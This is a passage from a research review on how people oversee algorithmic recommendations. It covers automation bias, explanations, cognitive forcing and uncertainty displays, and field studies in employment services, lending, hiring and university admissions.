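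Participants who could adjust the algorithm's recommendations did so 63% of the time. Their final predictions were slightly less accurate, missing the truth by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for those who could not adjust. More worrying for oversight, they adjusted only 60% of the recommendations that were off by 26 percentiles or more, compared with 64% of the others. When they did adjust, they also changed these worst recommendations by less (9.6 percentiles on average, compared with 11.3 for the others).

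The four-point gap isn't enough to conclude that people are especially likely to miss large errors. Everyone saw the same 20 profiles, so the large errors came from about five students, who may have been unusual in some way. Sele and Chugunova also found that participants adjusted very high and very low recommendations less often. It is safer to conclude that participants couldn't identify the large errors at all. The model made its worst predictions for students who did much better or worse than their profiles suggested, and participants had only the same profiles as the model to go on.

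Letting participants adjust recommendations raised the share of choices favouring the algorithm over an equally accurate human from 66% to about 73%. It also made participants more confident in the predictions they submitted.

Ben Green and Yiling Chen had reported similar problems in 2019. In *Disparate Interactions*, they asked online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. Workers who saw a risk assessment's prediction were still less accurate than the risk assessment alone, and they couldn't judge its accuracy or their own. Using the risk assessment also led them to make higher risk predictions about Black defendants and lower ones about white defendants. In a second paper that year, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen added loan decisions and tried several ways of presenting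 the tool. Some of these improved accuracy, but none led people to rely on the tool more when it performed better. The participants were lay people doing short online tasks, so the results don't show how a judge would behave.

### Whether a better algorithm makes reviewers less attentive

In the model in Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper, a recruiter has to decide whether a job candidate is good. An AI gives the candidate a score s between 0 and 1. If a share p of candidates is good and the AI's precision is a, the recruiter's probability that this one is good becomes

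P(good | s) = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1−p)·(1−s)^(a−1)]

When a = 1 the score is worthless, and as a grows the probabilities move towards 0 and 1. The recruiter can act on the score or read the file, which always gives her the right answer but has a cost C. A right decision is worth 1 to her, so she reads the file only when her probability lies between C and 1 − C. A more precise AI leaves fewer candidates in that range, so she reads fewer files.

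The table works this out for an employer with equally many good and bad candidates and a reading cost of 0.1.

| AI alone is right | Files the recruiter reads | Her final decisions are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 80% | 99.0% |
| 85% | 49% | 98.4% |
| 95% | 16% | 99.1% |

Improving the AI's accuracy from 75% to 85% makes the final decisions slightly worse, because the recruiter stops reading files that would have revealed its mistakes. The recruiter is better off, since the effort she saves outweighs the accuracy she loses, but an employer who cares only about accuracy is worse off. The effect also depends on how much effort reading takes (C). If C is 0.25, the 85% AI leads to better decisions than the 75% one (94.5% right against 93.8%).

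The model relies heavily on the assumption that reading always reveals the truth. An attentive recruiter in the model therefore never makes an unjustified override, whereas real reviewers make many. Dell'Acqua adopts the assumption for simplicity and argues that the same tension would remain if effort only made the recruiter more accurate.

He tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 job applications for a software engineering post. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so he knew which candidates met the standard. The recruiters had to judge maths ability alone. One group had no AI. The others had an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or practically 100% of the time, and they knew how accurate theirs was. The first 12 applications were practice with feedback. The results cover the other 32 applications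 and only the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 30 seconds on each application, compared with about 19 seconds for those with the 85% AI and 20 for those with none. They didn't click on significantly more of the information. Their decisions were right about 75.4% of the time, compared with 74.4% with the 85% AI and 72.3% with no AI. The one-point gap between the two AI groups could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). Recruiters with the 75% AI had a clearer lead on a score that also counted their stated confidence, but the difference was only borderline significant. This is decent evidence that the better AI made recruiters spend less time, but weak evidence that it made their decisions worse.

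The rates of agreement with the AI allow a rough count of good and bad overrides.

| Per 100 applications | 75% AI | 85% AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 25 | 15 |
| Overrides | 47 | 26 |
| Overrides that corrected the AI | about 24 | about 8 |
| Overrides that introduced an error | about 23 | about 18 |

On these figures, recruiters with the weaker AI caught nearly all of its mistakes, while those with the stronger AI caught about half. The first figure seems too high for people who were right only 72% of the time on their own, and small errors in the averages would change it noticeably. The weaker AI's mistakes may also have been easier to spot. Still, the direction of the difference fits Dell'Acqua's theory that attention helps people tell right outputs from wrong ones. Catching more mistakes didn't help the employer much, because the recruiters also rejected nearly as many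 correct recommendations.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, objects that the 85% accurate AI would have beaten both groups if the recruiters had always followed it. He also points out that the two groups read different descriptions of their AI, with one described as making "a few mistakes" and the other "some mistakes", for instance. It is therefore unclear whether the accuracy figure or the wording changed the recruiters' behaviour. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the difference in time.

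The recruiters with the near-perfect AI had read that its recommendations were right in more than 99% of cases, but they still overrode about 15% of them. Nearly all of those overrides were mistakes, so the recruiters would have done better to accept every recommendation.

### Professionals overseeing discriminatory advice

An output can also be wrong because it treats people unfairly. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, studied this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. It published the results for policymakers in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), which followed a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

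The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The professionals then chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these people. A third of the professionals decided alone, a third had help from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, and the rest had help from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had solved more sums or repaid more.

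Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. Those who used it discriminated against women, and it also shifted their choices against Italians. Those who used the fair AI no longer favoured women over men, but they still discriminated by nationality. The professionals followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one.

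The professionals didn't follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The generic AI therefore changed the pattern of discrimination even though the professionals often departed from its grades. A low rate of agreement with an algorithm doesn't prove that reviewers are removing its bias.

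Ignorance of the bias isn't a good explanation, because the researchers had told participants that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate. The screen also gave participants a visible reason to doubt the AI's recommendations. It listed each applicant's characteristics with plus and minus signs, so a participant might see two pluses beside "male" and two minuses beside "female".

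Correcting the bias would have cost most participants money. The generic AI was more accurate than the fair one in the researchers' tests, and most participants would have earned more by always following either AI than they did with their own choices. The experiment therefore can't distinguish participants who failed to correct the bias from those who preferred the higher payment. In follow-up interviews, 13 volunteers described themselves as representatives of their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. People in that position need to spot a discriminatory recommendation and also know that their employer wants it changed.

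Gaudeul and colleagues' analysis gives little support for their conclusion that professionals showed selective adherence, following the generic AI more when it shared their preferences. Participants' stated preferences influenced their choices about equally whether they had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI.

### The average across experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone in the same experiment.

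That average combines opposite results. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises the meta-analysis as finding that combinations of people and AI typically did better than either alone when the people were more accurate, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues collected showed the same split. Combinations also tended to lose accuracy on decisions and to gain on creating content. Checking an algorithm's output is a decision task, and organisations usually adopt an algorithm because they expect it to be more accurate than their staff, so oversight tends to meet both conditions under which combinations do worse. The experiments from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no clear gain or loss.

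An automated update by the same research team, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), found a slightly smaller benefit over people working alone (0.53) and a loss of 0.35 against the better of the person or the AI working alone. The loss could plausibly be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.52, a range that includes the earlier figure, so it may not have grown. Results still varied enormously between experiments. The comparison with people working alone draws on 1,955 measured effects, but only 171 of these came with a result for the AI alone. The rest can't show whether people improve on the AI, which is what anyone deciding whether to add a reviewer needs to know.

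The measured loss from combining people and AI may be slightly overstated. When the two are about equally accurate, which one scores higher in a given experiment depends on chance, and using the higher score as the benchmark makes the combination look worse. This effect can't explain large losses like the one among Dell'Acqua's recruiters who used the 85% accurate AI.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes from this literature that adding a person to decisions where the AI is already stronger has repeatedly made results worse "unless the collaboration is deliberately designed". Researchers have tested several such designs.

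### Committing to a view first

Cognitive forcing means making reviewers commit to a view before they see the algorithm's output. In many public-sector systems, officials see the output first, then press one button to confirm it or another to change it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes this arrangement and suggests that the output probably acts as an anchor, because officials never state a judgement of their own.

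*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that both lay people and physicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgement. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance. Neither result is enough to show that people got better at telling wrong advice from right, because someone who becomes less willing to accept any advice will reject more of both.

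The heart-sound trial tested cognitive forcing with both kinds of advice and found no overall improvement in accuracy. In the last block, where all the advice was wrong, physicians who answered first were less accurate (52%) than those who saw the recommendation first (65%). The physicians who answered first had written down their own answers and then gave them up when the system disagreed. The pattern across the four blocks differed significantly between the groups, but the gap in the last block is only about 1.7 standard errors, so it is weak evidence that answering first does harm and better evidence against a large benefit.

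Committing to a judgment before seeing the algorithm's output may still be worth the extra time. It records the reviewer's unaided view and, as Schlicker and colleagues suggest, may keep physicians in practice.

### Explanations

An explanation, such as the SHAP list that some employment counsellors saw, is supposed to let a reviewer spot bad reasoning behind an output. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 by having clinicians diagnose patients with the help of AI predictions, some of which came from deliberately biased models. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points. With explanations, the loss was still about 9 points. The explanations therefore recovered at most a small part of the lost accuracy, although clinicians who saw a standard model's predictions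 with explanations were about 4 points more accurate than with no AI.

Explanations can also make a wrong output more persuasive. In the research that Columbia DBMI describes, physicians deferred especially strongly when they saw a language model's explanation before making up their minds. According to the article, physicians use an explanation to check their own thinking, while less experienced readers tend to adopt it. If that is right, an explanation helps a reviewer who already has a view to compare it with, so it may need to come after she has formed one. One of the designs Green and Chen tested included an explanation, but participants still didn't match how much they relied on the tool to how well it performed.

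### Showing uncertainty

Schlicker and colleagues recommend uncertainty indicators but did not test any. An older experiment by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), tested one by showing people the AI's confidence in each prediction. This helped them trust the AI more when it was more likely to be right. They became better at telling reliable predictions from unreliable ones, which a design that only made them more sceptical would not achieve.

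Showing participants the AI's uncertainty didn't make their final decisions more accurate, perhaps because cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too. The display might be more useful to a physician who can order another test than to a participant who can only guess.

A confidence score can also become unreliable when the system that produces it does. If the heart-sound system had kept reporting high confidence as its recommendations got worse, the display would have given physicians another reason to doubt their own judgment. The overall accuracy figure they saw, 96%, was already out of date because the recommendations had worsened.

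### Training and experience

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a reader study by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience helped radiologists catch wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

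| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, and were just as accurate when the suggestion was right. They were better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, not just more inclined to reject suggestions. Even so, when the suggestion was wrong, they were wrong more than half the time.

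Other experiments do not show the same benefit from experience. In the heart-sound trial, experience made no difference to the results, although only 11 participants were experienced physicians. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, more experienced recruiters did better with the 75%-accurate AI but worse with the near-perfect one, which suggests that they were more willing to override the AI whether or not it was right.

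There is less evidence on whether courses about how AI systems fail help reviewers than on whether experience reading mammograms does. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which all the physicians had already had AI training and the groups differed only in whether the model's advice contained errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial, with 72 participants who were also AI-trained, that tested a nudge meant to make physicians match their scrutiny to the quality of the advice. Neither trial had an untrained comparison group, so they cannot show whether training improves a physician's ability to tell wrong advice from right.

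## Field experiments in employment offices, lending and admissions

In Wan and colleagues' experiment, counsellors at the European employment service rated jobseekers as part of their ordinary work, and the researchers could later check who had found a job. The experiment is a rare chance to see what happens to real decisions when an algorithm contradicts the person reviewing it.

### How the researchers identified the conflict

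The experiment ran in six job centres from October 2019 to June 2020. All counsellors saw the model's rating and a numerical risk score. The researchers randomly chose three centres, with 79 counsellors, to also receive SHAP explanations. The other three centres had 77 counsellors. The researchers collected the outcomes in December 2021, when enough time had passed to know who had spent a year out of work.

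For a high rating, the explanation listed the six features that had raised the jobseeker's risk most, and for a low rating, the six that had lowered it most. A medium rating came with three of each. A counsellor who doubted a high rating therefore saw only features that supported it.

Wan and colleagues inferred what the counsellors believed about graduates from the behaviour of the 77 who saw no explanations, without asking them. They ran two LASSO regressions, which drop all but the most predictive features. This suited their assumption that people predict outcomes from only a few features.

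One regression predicted the algorithm's rating from the jobseeker's features, to approximate the pattern a counsellor might notice after seeing many ratings. Of the nine features it retained, having a degree was among those associated with high ratings, but its coefficient was small (0.13, compared with 1.16 for receiving a social integration subsidy). The other regression predicted whether counsellors lowered, kept or raised the rating. Having a degree had the largest coefficients of any feature in this regression. Counsellors tended to lower graduates' ratings (0.46) and tended not to raise them (−0.39).

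A college degree was the only feature on which the two lists clearly pointed in opposite directions, so the rest of the study examines that conflict. Age was also on both lists, but it was mostly associated with counsellors leaving the rating unchanged.

One weakness of this method is that a high rating can only stay where it is or go down, so counsellors will lower more ratings in any group that the algorithm often rates high, even if they have no particular belief about that group. The regression, as Wan and colleagues describe it, does not hold the algorithm's rating constant. This can't fully explain the result for graduates, because the subsidy and being over 56 were much more strongly associated with high ratings than a degree was, and neither was among the features that predicted adjustments. But in their 2022 paper on the same experiment, Wan and colleagues list the subsidy among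 the features that led counsellors to lower ratings. By the later paper's reasoning, that would be a second conflict, this time over the algorithm's strongest sign of risk. The conflicts that researchers find seem to depend partly on how they set up the regression.

### What the explanations did to accuracy

The main analysis covers 5,728 high ratings from the algorithm. A final rating counted as accurate if it matched the outcome. Medium and low both counted as predictions that the person would not become long-term unemployed, so changing a high rating to either one always contradicted the algorithm's prediction.

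Final ratings were less accurate in centres that showed explanations than in centres that did not. The gap was 3.5 percentage points when the explanation did not mention college. When it did, the gap was 13.9 points, measured against cases in the other centres where an explanation would have mentioned college. The study's main result is the 10.4-point difference between these two gaps, holding the risk score and the quarter of the year constant.

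Wan and colleagues also separated the ratings that counsellors kept from those they changed. Their published coefficients add up to the following differences in accuracy, in percentage points, between centres with and without explanations.

| | College not in the explanation | College in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Counsellor kept the high rating | −2 | −7 |
| Counsellor changed it | +2 | −19 |

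Most of the loss came where counsellors changed the output, but accuracy fell in both rows of the right-hand column. If the explanation had only made counsellors more willing to override, they would have changed some ratings they had doubts about but would otherwise have kept. That would have made the changed ratings less accurate and the kept ones more accurate. The fall in both suggests that counsellors had become worse at telling wrong high ratings from right ones. This is tentative, because the fall for kept ratings is small enough to be chance.

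The coefficients also contain a result that Wan and colleagues do not discuss. In the centres without explanations, the ratings that counsellors changed were about 27 points more accurate for these graduates than for other jobseekers, compared with only about 5 points in the centres with explanations. Doubts about graduates were therefore among the counsellors' better reasons for overriding the algorithm, but only in centres that did not show them its reasoning.

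Those overrides improved on the algorithm only if more than half of them were right. In the centres without explanations, changed ratings for other jobseekers were 43 percentage points less accurate than kept ones with the same risk score. More than half of these overrides could have been right only if more than 93% of the kept ratings were, which is hard to believe. For the graduates, the gap was 16 points, so the overrides would have helped if more than about 66% of the kept ratings were right. With explanations, the gap grew to 28 points and the threshold to about 78%.

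This pattern fits Wan and colleagues' account of how explanations sharpen epistemic conflict. The explanation shows only six of the model's ninety-five features, and one of the six contradicts something the counsellor believes. She focuses on that feature and neglects the rest of the file, a mistake Wan and colleagues call causal overattribution. Dealing with the contradiction also takes mental effort.

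Without an explanation, a counsellor might lower a graduate's risk rating because he has just finished a good internship and interviews well. If the screen lists "college" as a reason for high risk, she might make the same change because that reason looks absurd, which is a weaker justification. The researchers did not measure what counsellors paid attention to, so this account of why accuracy fell is still a hypothesis.

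When the explanation included college, counsellors who kept the high rating were about 0.17 points more confident on the five-point scale, and those who changed it were about 0.16 points less confident, compared with the effect of explanations that left college out. Wan and colleagues suggest that the explanation cleared up confusion for counsellors who went along with it and drew the others' attention to the clash. The drop in confidence among those who changed the rating was in a sense justified, because their changes had become less accurate. A service could therefore ask for a second look whenever a counsellor reports low confidence in overriding a rating. The shifts are small, though, and the regression explains less than 5% of the variation in confidence.

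### How far to trust the result

The published p-value for the 10.4-point effect is below 0.001, but the researchers assigned explanations by centre because the software did not allow them to do so by counsellor. There are only 20 ways to pick three centres out of six, so a test that relied on that random choice alone could not produce a p-value below 0.05, or below 0.10 if it allowed for effects in either direction, however large the effect was. One centre also handled 62% of the registrations in the group without explanations, so the comparison is largely with a single office.

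However, a difference between centres would have to be unusual to produce this result. If counsellors in the three centres with explanations had been weaker in general, they would have done worse with everyone, not mainly with graduates whose degree was on the screen. A worse local job market for graduates does not fit well either. It would have made the overrides there less accurate and the high ratings that counsellors kept more accurate, but the kept ratings were if anything less accurate.

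The researchers inferred the belief only at the group level, from counsellors in the centres without explanations, and assumed that the other 79 held it too. Some of those 79 may have had no view about graduates or may have agreed with the algorithm, in which case the effect on counsellors who did disagree could be larger than the estimate. The estimated effect could also have little to do with belief, because almost anyone may find "college" an odd reason to expect unemployment. With only one conflicting feature, nobody can separate the effect of contradicting a belief from the effect of mentioning a degree.

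The pandemic is a more difficult problem. Final ratings in the high-risk group were about 8 points more accurate in the first and second quarters of 2020 than in late 2019, probably because lockdowns kept people out of work, as high ratings had predicted. The analysis adjusts for the average shift but not for any shift particular to graduates. In an ordinary year, more graduates might have found jobs, and more of the same overrides would then have been correct. Counsellors in both groups worked through the same pandemic, so it can't by itself explain why the explanations made a difference, but it could have changed the size of the effect. Wan and colleagues limit their claim that the conflict worsened decisions to the period of the pilot.

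Disagreement between an employment counsellor and an algorithm could help if the counsellor knows things the algorithm doesn't, and there is some evidence that counsellors do. In *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling*, Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024) compared ways of choosing jobseekers for counselling in Flanders and found that counsellors appeared to have valuable private information about the jobseekers.

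### Confidence without conflict

An explanation can also mislead by matching the reviewer's own reasoning. In their 2022 paper, Wan and colleagues identified the seven features that best predicted the counsellors' final ratings, including age, the subsidy and previous long-term unemployment, and counted how many were among the six in the explanation. When at least four were, seeing the explanation raised confidence by 0.28 points relative to cases with no overlap, 0.08 points relative to cases with at most one shared feature, and 0.03 points relative to cases with at most two.

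One concern is that explanations may lead reviewers to treat people with the same score unfairly. For example, an algorithm might predict that two job applicants will perform equally well, with an explanation that credits one applicant's PhD and the other's online certificate. A manager who believes in PhDs will feel surer about the first prediction and hire that applicant, even though the two predictions are equal.

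Final ratings include every rating that a counsellor left unchanged, so the seven features partly describe the algorithm. Five of them are also among the nine features that the 2024 paper attributes to the algorithm. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that, strictly speaking, the model describes the algorithm and the human together.

The two papers' findings also conflict. The 2022 paper reports that counsellors who lowered a rating were about 0.10 points more confident when the explanation showed at least two of the features, such as a degree, that usually led them to lower ratings. The 2024 paper finds that showing a degree made counsellors less confident when they lowered a high rating. This may be partly because the 2022 measure counts shared features whether the explanation treats them as reasons for low risk or for high risk. A degree supports the counsellor's belief when it is listed as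 a reason for low risk, but contradicts it when listed as a reason for high risk. The 2024 paper looks only at high ratings, where a degree can only contradict the counsellor's belief, so it is the better guide to how such conflict affects confidence.

The 2022 paper recommends training people in how the algorithm generally works and where it fails, discouraging them from reading explanations as causes, and auditing the final decisions as well as the model. The 2024 paper goes further and sets out four conditions for better communication:

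- **Understanding.** The counsellor should learn how developers trained the model and why a degree might go with higher risk.
- **Reciprocity.** The system should take in something of what the counsellor believes, so that information does not only flow one way.
- **Negotiability.** The two should be able to set out arguments and evidence, find biases and compare how confident each is.
- **A shared reality.** The counsellor should find out afterwards where she was wrong and where the algorithm was.

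Wan and colleagues tested none of these. Feedback on outcomes looks the most practical, because the service already records who finds work. It is also the only one of the four that could settle whether the counsellors are right about graduates. Outcomes take a year to arrive, but the service could start by showing counsellors how their overrides from the previous year turned out.

### Caseworkers in Fribourg

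An earlier experiment in Switzerland avoids two of these weaknesses, because the researchers asked each caseworker for her own forecast and randomised case by case. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) analyses 3,183 jobseekers who registered with the public employment service in the canton of Fribourg between October 2013 and February 2014. After the first meeting with each jobseeker, the caseworker estimated how many days that person would need to find a job. She then saw an algorithm's estimate for a random half of her clients. The service hoped that the 86 caseworkers would give more support to people who were predicted to take a long time to find work.

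The algorithm predicted poorly. It explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, while the caseworkers' own estimates explained 3.3%. When a caseworker's estimate was 100 days longer for one client than for another, the actual spell was about 33 days longer on average. The same gap between two of the algorithm's predictions corresponded to a difference of 4 days. Even so, about 60% of its predictions pointed the caseworker in the right direction, partly because the algorithm was less optimistic than the caseworkers. Both underestimated how long people would stay unemployed, the caseworkers by 82 days on average and the algorithm by 65.

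Caseworkers gave a second estimate about three months later, though only 37% of the cases have both estimates. Those who had seen the prediction lowered their estimates by about 8 days more than those who hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Ignoring the algorithm was sensible given its poor record, but an observer who didn't know that record might call it automation neglect.

Their behaviour changed more than their beliefs did, and in the opposite direction to what the service wanted. The table gives Arni and Körtner's estimates, in percentage points, of how seeing the prediction changed the share of jobseekers who got a second meeting within 30 days.

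| | Algorithm predicts up to 90 days | 91–180 days | Over 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker expects up to 90 days | +12.9 | +5.5 | −3.6 |
| Caseworker expects 91–180 days | 0.0 | −7.0 | −0.5 |
| Caseworker expects over 180 days | +5.9 | −2.2 | +0.4 |

Among people predicted to be unemployed only briefly, showing the prediction to the caseworker raised the share who found work within three months by about 6.6 percentage points, with no sign that they ended up in worse-paid jobs. People with long predictions did not benefit. The largest increase was among those whom both the caseworker and the algorithm expected to leave unemployment quickly, and who presumably needed help least, though the estimates for individual groups are imprecise.

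Arni and Körtner explain this by how supervisors judge caseworkers. Without a prediction, a long spell might be the caseworker's fault or might just be a hard case. With one, the supervisor has a benchmark. If the supervisor tolerates a spell of up to κ times the prediction p, and the caseworker expects b days without extra effort, she must shorten the spell by at least this fraction to avoid blame:

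e = 1 − κp / b

When κ = 1, a caseworker who expects a spell of 80 days and sees a prediction of 70 has to shorten it by 12.5%, which an extra meeting might achieve. If she expects 200 days and sees 70, she has to shorten it by 65%, and she may reasonably give up. If the prediction is longer than her own estimate, she has no reason to worry.

The model matches the main pattern, but Arni and Körtner assume that supervisors saw the predictions and used them this way. They argue against the usual alternative, that caseworkers focus on easy successes, because caseworkers who saw no prediction did not hold more meetings with the clients they thought would leave soon. But a caseworker looking for easy successes might act only once a second forecast had confirmed her own. On either account, the prediction affected jobseekers in a way that did not depend on whether the caseworker believed it, so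 a study that measured only her beliefs would have missed this effect.

### Admissions officers and an arbitrary score

Algorithms can also be wrong in an arbitrary way. Two models with the same overall accuracy often score the same person differently, and an organisation can end up deploying one rather than the other almost by chance. If reviewers follow the score, who is admitted depends on which model was deployed.

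*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at a highly selective American university during its 2022 admissions cycle. The researchers built two models that predicted admission from the same features, one trained on a single past year of applications and the other on two. Each model scored applicants from 1 to 10. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave different scores to 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants. The researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw, so they could measure the effect of a more favorable score without knowingly giving any applicant a less well-founded one.

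Algorithmic sensitivity is the study's term for the average change in the chance of admission when officers see the higher of an applicant's two scores instead of the lower. The estimate was 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.21). The effect did not grow steadily as the gap between the scores widened, and where the models differed by three points or more, the estimates jumped between positive and negative.

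This university admits so few people that even a fraction of a percentage point can matter. Among applicants whose scores differed, roughly 4.0% were admitted when officers saw the lower score and 4.4% when they saw the higher one, a relative increase of about a tenth. The data are also compatible with an effect of just over one percentage point, which would raise an applicant's chances by more than a quarter. The experiment shows that officers do not simply copy the score, but not that the choice of model was harmless to every applicant.

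It is also unclear how much, if at all, the officers used the score. Lee and colleagues call the scores "consequential inputs" because officers admitted more applicants with high displayed scores than with low ones. But the models had learned to predict the university's decisions, so that relationship would appear even if every officer had ignored the score. Elsewhere they say more cautiously that officers may have given the score little weight, or may have given it real weight while discounting small differences. Their design can't distinguish between these explanations.

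The distinction matters for oversight because an officer who ignores the score is immune to its errors but also gains nothing when it is right. The experiment can't show whether the officers resisted bad scores in particular, since no outcome shows whom the university should have admitted. The officers had good conditions for independent judgement. They were experienced, they read essays and recommendation letters, and the university presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, not as a recommendation. Lee and colleagues did not vary any of these conditions, and they warn against reading the result as an endorsement of having a human in the loop.

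### Loan evaluators who disagreed at the right time

The most encouraging field result comes from lending. In *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), human evaluators assessed loan applications together with an algorithm, and the joint decisions were better than those of either alone. The size of the improvement varied across four conditions, in which the evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicant and either saw the algorithm's rationale or did not. None of the seven clinical studies collected by Campagner and colleagues found such complementarity when the AI was more accurate than the physicians.

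Tian Lu, one of the researchers, described the mechanism in the ASU News interview *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*. The algorithm was already highly accurate, so following it was usually right, and disagreeing too much made decisions worse. The gain came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected a specific mistake. Showing the rationale did not make evaluators override the algorithm much more often, but it made their overrides more selective and effective. The main benefit was that they rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones.

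The algorithm's self-contradictions helped evaluators choose. In a hypothetical case, it might recommend rejecting an applicant while highlighting a steady income and a clean repayment record. An evaluator can see that something is off without a theory about borrowers. In Buijsman and Veluwenkamp's terms, the contradiction is an undercutting defeater, because it gives a reason to doubt the recommendation without showing that the applicant will repay.

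Wang and colleagues also found that general differences in how the evaluators and the algorithm made decisions, such as an evaluator giving more weight to income, led to more disagreement but did not improve the results.

The information evaluators have also seems to matter. *1 + 1 > 2?* reports a related two-stage field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators did not improve on the machine's decisions when they had only a large amount of information or only the machine's explanations. When they had both, the default rate fell significantly below that of the machine alone. The explanations apparently prompted them to think again and to connect a newly noticed feature with others they had overlooked. The gap between men and women also shrank.

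*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at a European savings bank, where giving a banker the final say over AI investment advice did not lower the quality of the advice. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a small-business lender's records and found that loan officers added more profit to an AI's recommendations when they gathered soft information, which is hard to record on a form, and less when their own interests diverged from the lender's.

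### Why the employment and loan results differ

The findings differ partly because the researchers compared different things. Wang and colleagues asked whether people and an algorithm together beat either alone, while Wan and colleagues asked whether an explanation improved decisions that people and an algorithm already made together. But the results also differ on a comparison both experiments made, between reviewers who saw the algorithm's reasons and reviewers who didn't. Seeing the reasons made the loan evaluators' overrides better and the counsellors' overrides of graduates' ratings worse.

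The most likely cause is a difference in what the reviewers could check the reasons against. The loan evaluators could sometimes see that the algorithm's output contradicted itself. The counsellors had little chance of seeing this when the rating was high, because the screen listed only features that had raised the risk, and six such reasons can't contradict one another or the rating. A counsellor was most likely to notice a contradiction between the list and her own beliefs, from which she couldn't tell whether she or the algorithm was wrong.

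On this reading, the two studies mostly agree. Wan and colleagues singled out disagreements based on a belief about a whole group of people. These resemble the general differences in judgement that caused disagreement among the loan evaluators without improving their decisions. The loan experiment also included a more useful kind of disagreement, which the employment service's screen made hard to find.

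The microloan evaluators reportedly looked at more of the file after seeing an explanation, whereas Wan and colleagues think the counsellors looked at less. Having plenty of information can't fully explain the difference, since a counsellor had the jobseeker's file and usually the jobseeker in front of her. A strong belief about one of the listed features may narrow a reviewer's attention, but neither team tested that. The pandemic may also have made the counsellors' optimism about graduates look worse than it was.

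In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acting as loan officers were more likely to override an AI's profit-maximising recommendation when the explanation showed that it had penalised non-White or female borrowers. If a study scored decisions only on repayment, some of these overrides would count as errors, even though the participants may have understood the prediction and objected to its use.

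An employment service could cheaply test the main explanation by showing counsellors the three strongest features on each side for a random half of high ratings, as the screen already did for medium ratings. If counsellors' overrides of graduates' ratings then became more accurate, the one-sided list was probably a large part of the problem. If accuracy did not change, the belief about graduates would be the more likely cause.

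## Records and workplace studies of systems in use

Few organisations let researchers randomise what their staff see, but many record what an algorithm recommended and what an official then decided. These records cover thousands of real decisions and show how often officials override an algorithm, but usually not whether the officials were right.

### The outcome nobody sees

When a judge overrides an algorithm's pretrial recommendation, the records provide evidence of whether she was right only if she released the defendant. They will show whether he came back to court and stayed out of trouble. If she detains someone the algorithm recommended releasing, nobody will find out whether that was a mistake, because a man in jail can't miss a court date.

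Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Lenders have it too, since they never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Employment services have a variant of it. If a jobseeker finds work after a caseworker sends him on a training course, nobody can tell whether he would have found it anyway.

Ignoring the gap can make reviewers look much better or worse than they are. Suppose judges release only those high-risk defendants who have a steady job and a family. These people may behave well, which will make the algorithm seem to exaggerate the risk. But the high-risk defendants who stayed in jail might have behaved as badly as it predicted if released.

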